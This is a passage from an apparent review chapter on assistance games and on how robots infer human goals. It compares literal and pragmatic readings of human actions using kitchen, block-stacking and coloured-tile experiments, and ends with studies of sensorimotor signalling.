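**The robot's belief update.** The robot applies Bayes' rule, using the person's choice rule as the likelihood:

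b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · b(θ)

The new belief is b′. The robot is pragmatic because it uses the probabilities for a person who is thinking about the robot's belief.

**The robot's choice.** The robot does not know θ, so it picks the action with the highest average value, weighting each goal by its belief and each human response by its probability:

π*(s, b) = the aᴿ that maximises Σ b(θ) · P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

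The sum runs over every goal θ and every action aᴴ, and π* is the robot's strategy.

**The value of the two actions.** This is the reward now plus the expected value of the next turn:

Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b′, aᴴ′, π*(s′, b′); θ)]

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and aᴴ′ is the person's next action. E is the average over possible next states and actions.

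These equations are circular. The value of waiting depends on what the robot will do next, which depends on what it infers from the wait. That inference depends on how likely people with each goal are to wait, which depends on the value of waiting.

Fisac and colleagues solve the equations backward in time. On the last turn, Q is just the immediate reward, because there are no later turns for the robot's new belief to affect. One turn earlier, the planner already has the value of every later situation for every belief the robot might hold. It searches for a choice rule and a belief update that are consistent with each other, records the resulting values, and repeats the process for each earlier turn until it reaches the start.

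The method assumes that the person can tell what the robot currently believes. Fisac and colleagues accept that people can only estimate this, and they use the randomness in the person's choices to account for the errors. The method can also have more than one solution, so a person and a robot could each follow a valid one and still misunderstand each other.

### ChefWorld

Fisac and colleagues tried the method in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with three ingredients. Spinach can be absent or chopped, tomatoes can be absent, chopped or puréed, and bread can be absent, sliced or toasted. The person and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. The pair earns a reward only for completing the meal the person wants.

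| Meal | Spinach | Tomatoes | Bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | None | Chopped, then puréed | Sliced, then toasted |
| Salad | Chopped | Chopped | Sliced, then toasted |

In their example, the person wants soup but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. The person can work towards the soup only by chopping tomatoes and slicing bread, which are also steps towards the salad. Puréeing the tomatoes would distinguish the two goals, but only the robot can do that.

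On the second turn, the person waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad, and knew the robot was unsure, would have used the turn to add spinach. It concludes that the goal is soup and helps finish it. A literal robot sees the same actions but fails, because it assumes the person acts as though the robot already knew the recipe. Such a person would have no special reason to add the spinach themselves. In the office-supplies game, a change in the person's behaviour was enough to help even a literal robot, but here the outcome depends on how the robot interprets the action.

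Fisac and colleagues then ran a version with four recipes, all equally likely at the start, and compared two teams. In the first, the person signalled and the robot expected it, while in the second, the person acted as an expert working alone and the robot used standard IRL. The table shows how often each team cooked the right meal.

| How reliably the person chooses | Standard IRL | Signalling person and pragmatic robot |
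|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, neither team does much better than the 25% expected from guessing the recipe at random, because the person's choices are too erratic to convey a message. As the person becomes more reliable, the signalling team does far better than the IRL team. At β = 2.5, it already does about as well as the IRL team does with a person who never makes a mistake.

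The comparison favors the method because the simulated person behaved exactly as the robot's human model predicted. It also changes the person and the robot together, so it cannot show which change caused the improvement.

### Why waiting works as a message

In the sandwich-or-soup task, a robot that interpreted the person literally assigned only a 0.60 probability to the person wanting a sandwich after seeing them fetch bread. Malik and colleagues found that under the optimal joint solution, the robot begins with the meat, which both meals need, and the person then prepares a tomato if they want soup or does nothing if they want a sandwich. A person cooking alone would not waste a turn this way, but the joint solution produces the right meal every time.

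The arithmetic is easiest to follow if the game lasts two turns, with the robot going first on each. After the robot has prepared the meat, three moves remain: the person's, the robot's and the person's again. The soup still needs three portions, one of bread and two of tomato, while the sandwich needs only two, both of bread. If the person waits for one move, they can still finish a sandwich but not soup, so waiting is strong evidence for the sandwich. Preparing tomato is strong evidence for soup because it would ruin a sandwich.

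Bread is the risky choice. Both meals use it, but the soup then needs two tomatoes in the two moves left, while the sandwich needs one more slice. Whatever the robot does next rules out at least one of the meals.

The robot's reading of bread also depends on a circular argument. If it takes bread to mean a sandwich, people making soup will avoid bread, so mainly people making sandwiches will choose it and the robot will be right. The robot would also be right if it took bread to mean soup, because people making sandwiches would then avoid bread, so both readings are fixed points.

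The next table shows the robot's belief after each first move, with β = 5 and the two meals equally likely beforehand. For the pragmatic robot, the right meal is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and the person makes no mistakes on the final move. The literal robot uses the earlier scoring, in which doing nothing is worth 0. A second portion of meat would ruin both meals, so the table doesn't include it.

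| Person's first move | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot that takes bread to mean a sandwich | Pragmatic robot that takes bread to mean soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Soup, 0.987 | Soup, 0.997 | Soup, 0.987 |
| Bread | Sandwich, 0.664 | Sandwich, 0.987 | Soup, 0.987 |
| Nothing | Sandwich, 0.664 | Sandwich, 0.987 | Sandwich, 0.997 |

The tomato and the wait mean the same thing under both fixed points, but the meaning of bread flips. A person who is not sure how the robot interprets bread can avoid the ambiguity by waiting. The literal robot, by contrast, treats a wait as the same weak evidence as a slice of bread, because in its model of people, waiting is a mistake they make slightly more often when they have fewer useful things to do.

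Waiting indicates that the person's goal is soup in ChefWorld but a sandwich here. Because the meaning varies, the robot has to work out each time which goal would have made the person do something else.

### A faster way to compute the solution

Fisac and colleagues' method and the original reduction to a POMDP both become slow as the number of recipes grows. In the original reduction, the planner chooses a complete set of instructions for the person on every turn, such as "if you want a sandwich, wait; if you want soup, prepare a tomato". With six recipes and four possible actions for the person, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sets of instructions, and combining each set with each of the robot's four actions gives 16,384 options per turn.

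Malik and colleagues noticed that nearly all of this work is unnecessary because the person knows the recipe. For each candidate set of robot responses to the person's actions, the planner can calculate what a person with any given recipe would choose. It therefore has to try only the robot's four actions instead of every set of instructions.

The algorithm works backward from the last turn. A candidate plan σ consists of a robot action aᴿ and a follow-up plan v(aᴴ) for each action the person might take in reply. For each plan, the planner does the following:

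1. It takes each combination s of a kitchen state and a recipe, and calculates how good each human action would be: Q(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α(s′). T is the probability of reaching the next state s′, α(s′) is the value of the follow-up plan from there, and the sum runs over the possible next states.
2. It feeds these values into the human model to find how likely the person is to choose each action.
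3. It calculates the value of the whole plan: α(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(aᴴ) · Q(s, aᴴ, σ). R(s) is the reward in the current state, and the sum runs over the person's actions.
4. It discards plans that can never be the best, whatever the robot believes, and moves back one turn.

On the first turn, the planner picks the plan with the highest average value under the robot's prior. Because each plan already specifies the robot's response to every action, the planner does not have to search for a matching belief update on every turn.

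Malik and colleagues call steps 1 to 3 the modified Bellman update. A Bellman update is the standard way to calculate the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. They proved that the modified version still finds the best strategy when the person is perfectly rational, and that it reduces the computation on each turn by a factor of the number of human actions raised to the power of the number of recipes. Step 2 also works with any human model that bases choices on the values from step 1, including the Boltzmann model, whereas the original reduction works only for a perfectly rational person.

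They timed both exact methods on kitchens with two ingredients.

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified method was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard one. Extra ingredients slowed both methods more than extra recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. For larger kitchens, Malik and colleagues used the same idea in approximate planners, which sample possible futures instead of working through all of them. In games with six or seven ingredients, only their modified sampling planner solved the problem within 30,000 samples.

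These kitchens are still tiny by household standards. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to building houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Their assistant trains a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next action, and plans with those predictions. To reach this scale, they gave up the pedagogic half of the pragmatic-pedagogic idea. They trained the assistant with a fixed human model, built partly from recordings of five people, that does not calculate how an action will change the assistant's belief.

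With the assistant's help, real players still completed houses with significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. Players especially liked that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant then broke others with the same fault. So an assistant can learn a good deal from people's actions without a model of deliberate signalling, although Laidlaw and colleagues did not test whether adding such a model would narrow the gap with the human helper.

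*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies tasks in which the person and the assistant need only one round of reasoning about each other. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and an assistant who play a short game repeatedly and must develop their signals as they play. The person's goal can change from one game to the next, and the assistant sees only the person's action and, afterwards, the reward.

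They gave efficient learning rules for both players that, over many rounds, earn an average reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and particular kitchens may be much easier. The guarantee requires the person to follow one of the learning rules, which an ordinary cook would not do.

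### How much depends on the person

Malik and colleagues also tested how well the signalling solution works when people behave differently from the model. They simulated a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes, and varied whether the person signalled and whether they made random mistakes. They paired each kind of person with four robots trained on different human models. The table gives the average success rate over the four robots.

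| Person's behaviour | No random mistakes | Random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Signals the recipe | 94% | 91% |
| Acts as if alone | 70% | 41% |

Random mistakes led to a loss of only about three percentage points when the person was signalling, but almost thirty when the person was not. This is probably because a signalling person chooses actions that clearly distinguish the recipes, so an occasional mistake causes less confusion. Designing a robot for someone who may not signal is a separate problem, but these results show how much an assistant can gain when people do.

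To find out whether they do, Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with 12 people aged 18 to 25, ten of whom had a technical background. Each person cooked with two virtual robots, one trained to expect signals and one trained with IRL. The games had three ingredients and two turns, and participants needed the robot's help to finish a meal. They played four games with each robot, one each with two, three, four and five possible recipes to choose from, in varying order. The experimenters described the first robot as a "student" that expected to be taught and the second as an "observer" that would learn by watching.

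Across all the games, the student robot's advantage was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The two robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes. With five, the student robot did much better, and the difference was significant. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it and nine found it easier to work with. They also rated it higher for fluency, trust and capability.

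The evidence is limited because each participant played only one five-recipe game with each robot, so the clearest result rests on 12 games per robot. The descriptions "student" and "observer" could have influenced both the ratings and how people played. Signalling is also easy to plan over two turns, and Malik and colleagues doubt whether people would manage it as well in a long task.

The participants' own accounts may be more informative than the scores. Many reported behaving much the same way with both robots, even though they knew that only one was designed to interpret their actions as teaching. One said that with both robots she had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

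## Choosing between a literal and a pragmatic reading

Developers usually do not know whether a person will deliberately signal their preferences to an assistant. An assistant that reads a signal literally learns less than the person was trying to show, while one that treats an ordinary action as a signal becomes too confident about something the person did not mean to convey. Researchers disagree about which mistake is safer to risk, and much of their evidence comes from one set of experiments on how people move when teaching.

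### Doing a task and showing it

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on the difference between doing a task and showing someone how to do it. It introduces them with the example of a cook who washes their hands after touching raw chicken and, when teaching a beginner, also makes sure the beginner sees them do it.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a small grid to one of three goals. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal, while the "showing" group earned one based on how well a partner did after watching their moves. Two equally short routes led to the goal in the upper right corner. Going up first was clearer, because going right first would also suit someone heading for the lower right corner. For the two goals where one route was clearer, the showing group took that route an average of 1.82 times per goal,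 against 1.05 for the doing group. The showing group did this even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway. They also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the researchers' model of teaching had not predicted.

The second experiment was the coloured-tile task that the previous section described from a later analysis. The researchers recruited sixty people and excluded two because of missing data. Each of the three colours could be safe or deduct points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Everyone first practised all eight, learning which colours deducted points and then applying that knowledge to a new grid. Half of them then just did the task, and the other half also showed it to a partner.

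| Average per person | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of steps on coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People who were showing often looped back and forth over the border between two safe colours. Nobody cooking for themselves would do the equivalent. The two groups still won about the same number of points, because steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. In most kitchens a detour uses up a turn, so these results may overstate how much people signal when doing so takes up turns.

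Ho and colleagues also gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which interprets them literally. It learned more from people who were showing than from people who were only doing the task, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations. A walk across orange tiles is evidence that orange is safe whether or not the walker meant it as a message, so a literal assistant can benefit from signals without recognising them as signals.

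### The argument for a literal assistant

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mismatch does more harm. Their argument covers any game in which the person and the robot share a payoff, which could be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's inference. It involves two kinds of person and two kinds of robot:

- The literal person, H₀, simply does the task.
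- The literal robot, R₀, responds to H₀ in the best possible way.
- The signalling person, H₁, does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ would.
- The pragmatic robot, R₁, responds to H₁ in the best possible way.

If U(H, R) is the payoff when person H works with robot R, the four pairings always have this order:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

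1. With a signalling person, R₁ does at least as well as R₀, because R₁ is the best response to that person.
2. With a literal robot, H₁ does at least as well as H₀, by the definition of H₁.
3. With a literal person, R₀ does at least as well as R₁, because R₀ is the best response to that person.

A robot that reads actions literally never does worse with a person who is signalling their preferences than a robot that reads actions pragmatically does with a person who is not. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal reading may be safer.

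They illustrate the two mistakes with a robot that knows people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a signalling person always takes the grass. If it is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. The robot initially considers the two possibilities equally likely, then sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot raises its probability that grass is forbidden to 2/3. A pragmatic robot becomes certain, because a signalling person would have used the grass if it were allowed.

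Suppose a right conclusion is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and waiting for more evidence is worth 0.75. After seeing someone walk on the pavement, the literal robot waits, while the pragmatic robot concludes that walking on the grass is forbidden. If they see someone walk on the grass, both conclude that it is allowed.

| | Signalling person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 1.00 | 0.75 |
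| Literal robot | 0.875 | 0.8125 |

These payoffs follow the theorem's order, but they do not favour the literal robot. A builder has to choose one robot for both kinds of people. Compared with the literal robot, the pragmatic robot here gains 0.125 with a person who signals and loses 0.0625 with a person who doesn't, so it does better on average if more than a third of people signal. In another task the loss could be much larger than the gain. The choice depends on how many people signal and on the size of the gaps between the payoffs, which the theorem doesn't give.

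The proof also assumes that each robot has an exactly correct model of the person it was designed for. The people can be irrational in many ways, provided that they do no worse with a literal robot by signalling than by just doing the task.

### The test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. They took their human models from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). In these models, the literal person and the signalling person both follow the Boltzmann model, but the signalling person earns an extra reward for each move that raises a literal observer's belief in the true reward function. Each robot began with all eight reward functions equally likely, watched a path, and then guessed the most probable one. A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time.

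As the theorem predicts, the literal robot was significantly more accurate with people who were showing than the pragmatic robot was with people who were only doing the task. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with the people who were showing, but this difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot therefore gained no detectable benefit from correctly assuming that the researchers had asked these people to teach.

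The pragmatic robot did outperform the literal one when Milli and Dragan replaced the real people with simulated ones who followed the signalling model exactly. The real demonstrators must therefore have differed from the model in some way that harmed the pragmatic robot more than the literal one.

People differed in which model fit them better. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the signalling model fit better for just 70.0% of those who were demonstrating it. When the researchers simulated a population in which people signalled only 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

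In another model, everyone mixes the two ways of acting, choosing each move by the signalling model with probability α and by the literal model otherwise. The best-fitting α for the whole group was 0.5. When every simulated person had that value, the pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time, but when each had the value that best fitted one of the real demonstrators, accuracy fell to 90% again. The individual values tended to cluster around two levels, so a robot designed for the average person would suit few actual people.

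This kind of variation explains only part of the result, because even at 90% the pragmatic robot still outperformed the literal one in simulation. The real demonstrators must also have departed from the model in other ways, perhaps through habits like the unpredicted swerving in the first experiment. Milli and Dragan consider these unknown departures the stronger reason to choose a literal robot.

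Ho and colleagues found that human observers of the same paths did benefit from a pragmatic reading. Observers were slightly more accurate, and also more confident, when they knew that a path was meant to communicate. They judged each colour separately, whereas a robot in Milli and Dragan's test had to get all three right, so the two results are hard to compare directly. Still, the results suggest that the problem is the formula for how people signal, not the idea of taking signals into account.

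### Why better predictions may not help

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate human model did not make its guesses about the reward function more accurate. They used the mixed model, which predicted the demonstrators' moves far better than either pure model; even a value of α as low as 0.01 or as high as 0.99 was a large improvement.

A model that predicts human actions better can even lead to worse inferences about goals. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example, adapted here to a kitchen. Suppose sandwich makers start with lettuce or bread, and soup makers start with bread or tomato. A designer has watched three sandwich makers, of whom two started with lettuce and one with bread, and six soup makers, of whom two started with bread and four with tomato. Two models make the same predictions about the sandwich makers but different ones about the soup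 makers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sandwich maker starts with bread | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that a soup maker starts with bread | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability of the nine observed choices | 0.0033 | 0.0008 |
| Belief in soup after seeing bread | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability of naming all nine goals correctly | 0.125 | 0.148 |

Model A makes the observed choices four times as likely, and it matches the soup makers' behaviour exactly. Model B is wrong about them but gives better guesses. Lettuce and tomato identify the meal under both models, so only the three people who chose bread matter, and two of those three were making soup. (The paper prints Model B's final figure with an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the result. The figure here follows from the paper's own formula.)

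The example relies on a bad prior. The robot treats the two meals as equally likely although soup was twice as common among the people observed, and Model B's mistake happens to compensate for this. With a prior of 2/3 for soup, Model A would score 0.148 and Model B 0.128. A correct human model with a correct prior would give the best inferences on average, but no designer has either. Designers should therefore judge a human model by how often it leads to the right goal, and not only by how well it predicts the next action.

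### A goal that a literal assistant cannot reach

Lazarski and Fisac replied to this argument in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They care less about average accuracy than about whether the person can control the outcome. A robot is corrigible, in their sense, if the person can steer it towards any goal, whatever it initially believed. They show that a literal robot can fail this test in a task with only two goals and four blocks.

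A person and a robot take turns placing blocks. The person has put down one block, and the robot has put another on top of it. Each will now add one more, starting with the person. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each block earns a point if it is correct and loses a point if it is not.

A literal robot reasons about someone building alone. That person would have to start at the side for the wide shape, but could start with either block for the tall one, so the probability of a side placement is 1 for the wide shape and 1/2 for the tall shape. If b is the robot's prior belief in the wide shape, Bayes' rule gives its belief after a side placement:

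b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With a prior of 0.2 for the wide shape, the robot's belief in it rises to 0.33. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it completes that shape by putting its block on top. If the person had started on top instead, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape and put its block at the side. Either first move therefore leads to the tall shape, even if the person wants the wide one. This happens whenever the prior is below 1/3.

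Lazarski and Fisac call this limit the inference ceiling. The calculation assumes that the person never makes a mistake, so the person cannot raise the ceiling by acting more carefully. A ceiling appears whenever every best action for one goal is also a best action for another. If the person's goal has k best actions and the other goal has m, a literal robot that starts with belief b in the person's goal can reach a belief of at most mb / (mb + k(1 − b)) after seeing one of the shared actions.

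The robot in the example has to place a block on every turn. If it could wait, it could easily avoid the problem by letting the person add the second side block.

### Removing the limit with one round of reasoning

The pragmatic robot models a person who knows how a literal robot would respond. It assumes that the literal robot makes occasional mistakes, following the Boltzmann model with β = 1. With a prior of 0.2, the literal robot would place its own block at the side 34% of the time after a side placement and 88% of the time after a top placement. The person can use these probabilities to work out how many points each move is likely to earn.

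| Person's move | Expected points if they want the wide shape | Expected points if they want the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the wide shape should now choose the side, and someone who wants the tall shape should choose the top. A person building the tall shape alone could start equally well with either placement. With a literal robot helping, the top is better because the robot can then be certain which shape the person wants, whereas after a side placement it might help with the wrong one. The pragmatic robot can therefore interpret a side placement as a request for the wide shape, and it adds the second side block.

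The imagined robot has to make occasional mistakes because a literal robot with this prior would otherwise complete the tall shape after either move. Both moves would then earn the same number of points, and the person would have no reason to prefer one. The real robot uses these imagined mistakes only to work out which action people are likely to associate with which goal, and does not make them on purpose.

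The conclusion is certain only if the person always picks the better move. The next table shows the probability the robot assigns to the wide shape after a side placement by less reliable people. The prior is still 0.2, and the literal robot assumes that a person working alone scores each block separately.

| Person's reliability (β) | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
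| 2 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Infinite (perfectly rational) | 0.33 | 1.00 |

With these numbers, the pragmatic robot builds the wide shape only if the person's β is about 3 or more. The result also depends on how reliable the imagined literal robot is. If that robot's β is 5 instead of 1, it so rarely responds to a side placement with another side block that the person gains almost nothing by choosing one move over the other. A person with β = 5 would then raise the pragmatic robot's belief to only 0.26, which is lower than the literal robot's. As the imagined robot becomes more reliable, the person's β has to grow exponentially to keep the signal clear.

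#### The algorithm and its conditions

Lazarski and Fisac turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response. Given the current state and the robot's prior, it does the following:

1. For each goal, it finds the actions that a perfectly rational person would take if they were working alone.
2. For each action the person might take, it calculates what a literal robot would believe afterwards.
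3. It uses that belief to calculate how likely the literal robot would be to make each response, allowing for occasional mistakes.
4. It calculates how valuable each of the person's actions would be under each goal, given those responses.
5. It lists the best action or actions for each goal.
6. If the same action is on the list for two goals, it stops and reports that the method does not apply.
7. It also stops if any listed action would earn less than the team could earn if the robot already knew the goal.
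8. Otherwise, it returns the list. When the person acts, the robot looks up the goal and helps as if the person had told it.

Computation grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player. Fisac's earlier ChefWorld method had to plan for every belief the robot might hold on every later turn. This method avoids that work because the robot has no uncertainty left after one action. If the task passes the checks in steps 6 and 7, and both players are perfectly rational, the resulting pair of strategies is optimal for the whole task because it earns as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

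Those checks rule out many tasks. Every goal needs an action of its own, so a person with four possible actions cannot signal which of 30 meals they want in a single step. Signalling also must not leave the person worse off. In the sandwich-or-soup game, waiting to signal a sandwich meets this condition only if enough turns remain to finish making it. A cook's first few actions usually narrow down the possible goals without identifying one, and the method does not yet cover such actions.

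The person also has to arrive at the same list as the robot. Lazarski and Fisac argue that ordinary behaviour gives the person and the robot the same natural starting point, just as two people who forget to agree on a time might both choose noon. They tested the method on the block example by calculation, not with people, so it is unknown whether someone who wants the tall shape would think to start at the top.

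### How far the reply answers the theorem

The block task can be scored the same way as the grass example. Suppose one person in five wants the wide shape, the robot knows this, and nobody makes mistakes. The table shows the share of people who get the shape they want.

| | Person signals | Person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

This matches Milli and Dragan's ranking, with a tie in the middle. The pragmatic robot does badly with people who act as if alone, because half of those who want the tall shape happen to start at the side and get the wide one. Here, it is better on average only if more than half of people signal. In general, if the prior probability b that a person wants the wide shape is below 1/3, the share of people who signal has to exceed (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). That is 78% when one person in ten wants the wide shape,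 and 14% when three in ten do.

The reply therefore does not refute the theorem. Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the result even if its model of them is inaccurate, and the example supports them. The literal robot's 80% is everyone who wants the tall shape, and people who want the wide one cannot get it however hard they try. With the pragmatic robot, someone who gets the wrong shape can get the right one next time by starting at the top. This helps little if the person uses the robot only once or never works out why the robot went wrong.

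### Which reading suits which task

Literal and pragmatic readings often lead to the same action, so a builder can start by finding where they lead to different ones. In the block task, this happens only if the prior belief in the wide shape is below 1/3. For each goal, the builder can calculate how strongly a literal assistant would believe in it after the person's most informative action. If that belief is strong enough to make the assistant help with the goal, a pragmatic reading adds little.

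A literal reading is the better default when people don't know an assistant is learning from their actions, as in old recordings of a kitchen. It also makes sense when the person is busy with something else, or when a confident mistake would be hard to undo, such as pouring stock over the wrong ingredients. People who deliberately signal their preferences will still help a literal assistant, as the IRL result from the coloured tiles shows. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might gain more by making robots easy to teach than by giving them more elaborate theories of teaching.

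A pragmatic reading is more useful when there are only a few possible goals, the person knows that the assistant is waiting for a cue, and the person can watch how it responds and adjust. Ho and Griffiths point out that people often show that they are communicating before they convey anything, for example by getting the other person's attention. A cook who looks at the robot before holding up the kale gives it a reason to read the next movement as a message.

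The assistant can also estimate whether each person signals. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, give it a joint belief over the goal θ and the person's teaching style φ, and update both after each action a in situation s:

b′(θ, φ) ∝ P(a | s, θ, φ) · b(θ, φ)

In one simulation, a robot sorts ten screws into short and long after a person points to one they consider short. Some people choose the longest screw that still counts as short, which shows the robot roughly where the boundary is. Others choose any short screw at random. Across 100,000 simulated people, a robot that learned each person's style made fewer errors than robots that assumed everyone had the same style. In one test, 90% of people chose the longest short screw, but the robot began by treating both styles as equally likely. It eventually performed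 as well as a robot that knew each person's style in advance. But on the first screw it did no better than a robot that assumed a fixed mixture of the two styles, because it had not yet learned anything about the person.

Suppose the robot in the block task initially assigns a 50% chance that the person signals. If the person starts at the top and turns out to want the tall shape, that chance rises to 67%, because a signaller who wants the tall shape would always start at the top, while someone acting as if alone would do so half the time. After three such tasks, it is 89%. When the same person later starts at the side, the robot has good reason to build the wide shape. A single side placement by someone who wanted the tall shape would be strong evidence against signalling, although the robot should allow for a slip.

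The approach assumes that a person's style stays the same and does not depend on what the robot does. Losey and O'Malley suggest gradually discounting old evidence if the style changes. Their simulated people mostly used styles that the robot had been designed to recognise, which real people are less likely to do. Ho and colleagues built an observer model that was uncertain about whether a person was communicating, and in the coloured-tile data it assigned a higher probability of communication to people who were showing. But Milli and Dragan's mixed model, which allowed for partial signalling in the same data, did not make the pragmatic robot's inferences more accurate.

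## Reading how a movement is made and how it is corrected

In the kitchen games and the block task, people signalled by choosing a different action, which could use up a turn. People can also signal by changing how they make a movement the task already requires, which psychologists call sensorimotor communication. For instance, a volleyball player who exaggerates a pass to the left sends the ball and shows teammates where it is going with the same arm movement, whereas pointing or nodding would only communicate.

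An assistant that can interpret a person's hand movements may identify their goal before they touch anything. This is difficult because hands swerve, rise and slow down for many reasons, most of them unrelated to the assistant.

### The price of a clearer movement

Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, describe signalling as a trade-off. An unusual movement takes more effort, but a partner is less likely to confuse it with a movement towards something else. In simplified form, the mover chooses the amount of signalling w that makes this sum as small as possible:

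J(w) = D(p_w ‖ p₀) + S(τ − P_w)

p₀ describes how the person usually makes the movement, including its natural variation, and p_w describes how they make it when signalling. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it represents the extra effort. P_w is the mover's estimate of the probability that the partner will assign to the right goal, and τ is the confidence the partner needs to recognise that goal. S is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the second term grows as the partner's confidence falls below τ. If only one cup is within reach, the partner can already tell where the hand is going, so signalling is not worth the effort.

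To find a clearer version of a movement, the model starts with the ways the person usually makes it and discards those that would also be common for another goal. For a reach to the right-hand cup, it keeps mostly the movements that someone reaching for the left-hand cup would rarely make. In a simulation of two reaches that began almost identically, the clearer versions separated early and a simulated observer recognised them sooner. They returned to the usual path near the target because the hand still had to arrive in the right place.

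The best way to signal a target depends on which other targets the observer might confuse it with. When the researchers added a third target in the centre, distinguishing left from centre took a larger and longer swerve than distinguishing left from right. A person who thinks the assistant is only choosing between left and right may therefore stop signalling too early.

In this theory, the observer doesn't have to realise that the movement is a signal. But an observer who knows both p₀ and p_w can estimate whether the person is signalling by checking which one fits the movement better.

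Pezzulo and colleagues also fitted the model to recordings of people grasping a bottle with a partner. It fitted best when the amount of signalling changed during the reach. The person may have stopped signalling because the partner seemed to have understood, or because a late swerve would have risked missing the bottle. The recordings do not show which explanation is right. The model also leaves out muscles and joints, and assumes that effort grows with the distance from the usual path.

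### Leaders and followers

In experiments on sensorimotor communication, one person, the leader, usually has information that the follower lacks, and neither may speak. Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues tested seven pairs of people in *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions* (2013). The partners sat at a table, each with a bottle-shaped object that was thin at the top and thick at the bottom. On each trial, the leader heard a tone that meant "top" or "bottom". The follower heard only "same" or "opposite", so had to watch the leader's hand. The pair earned money for grasping their objects at the same moment.

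The participants were told nothing about leading or signalling, but they raised their wrists higher on the way to the top when leading than when following, and kept them lower on the way to the bottom. When grasping the thin part, leaders also opened their fingers less and varied less from trial to trial. Their hands reached top speed earlier, which may have given followers more time to watch the slower final approach.

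Followers' movements were less reliable evidence. When a follower had to grasp the bottom while the leader grasped the top, the follower's wrist rose too, as if copying the leader. This effect was strongest in trials where the pair was least synchronised. An assistant that interpreted the follower's raised wrist as a signal for "top" would be wrong.

In *Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action* (Vesper and Richardson, 2014), pairs tapped targets in time with each other, but only the leader knew which target came next. Leaders lifted their hands higher than usual, and higher still for more distant targets, but only if the follower had a full view of the movement. Independent observers could use these differences to predict the target. Leaders therefore seemed to raise their hands to help the follower.

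A larger experiment complicates that conclusion. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Space-time mapping relationships in sensorimotor communication during asymmetric joint action*, first recorded 65 people pressing keys alone, as a baseline for each person's ordinary movements. The same people then pressed the keys for a fictitious partner, supposedly in another room, who could hear how long each key was held down but could not see anything.

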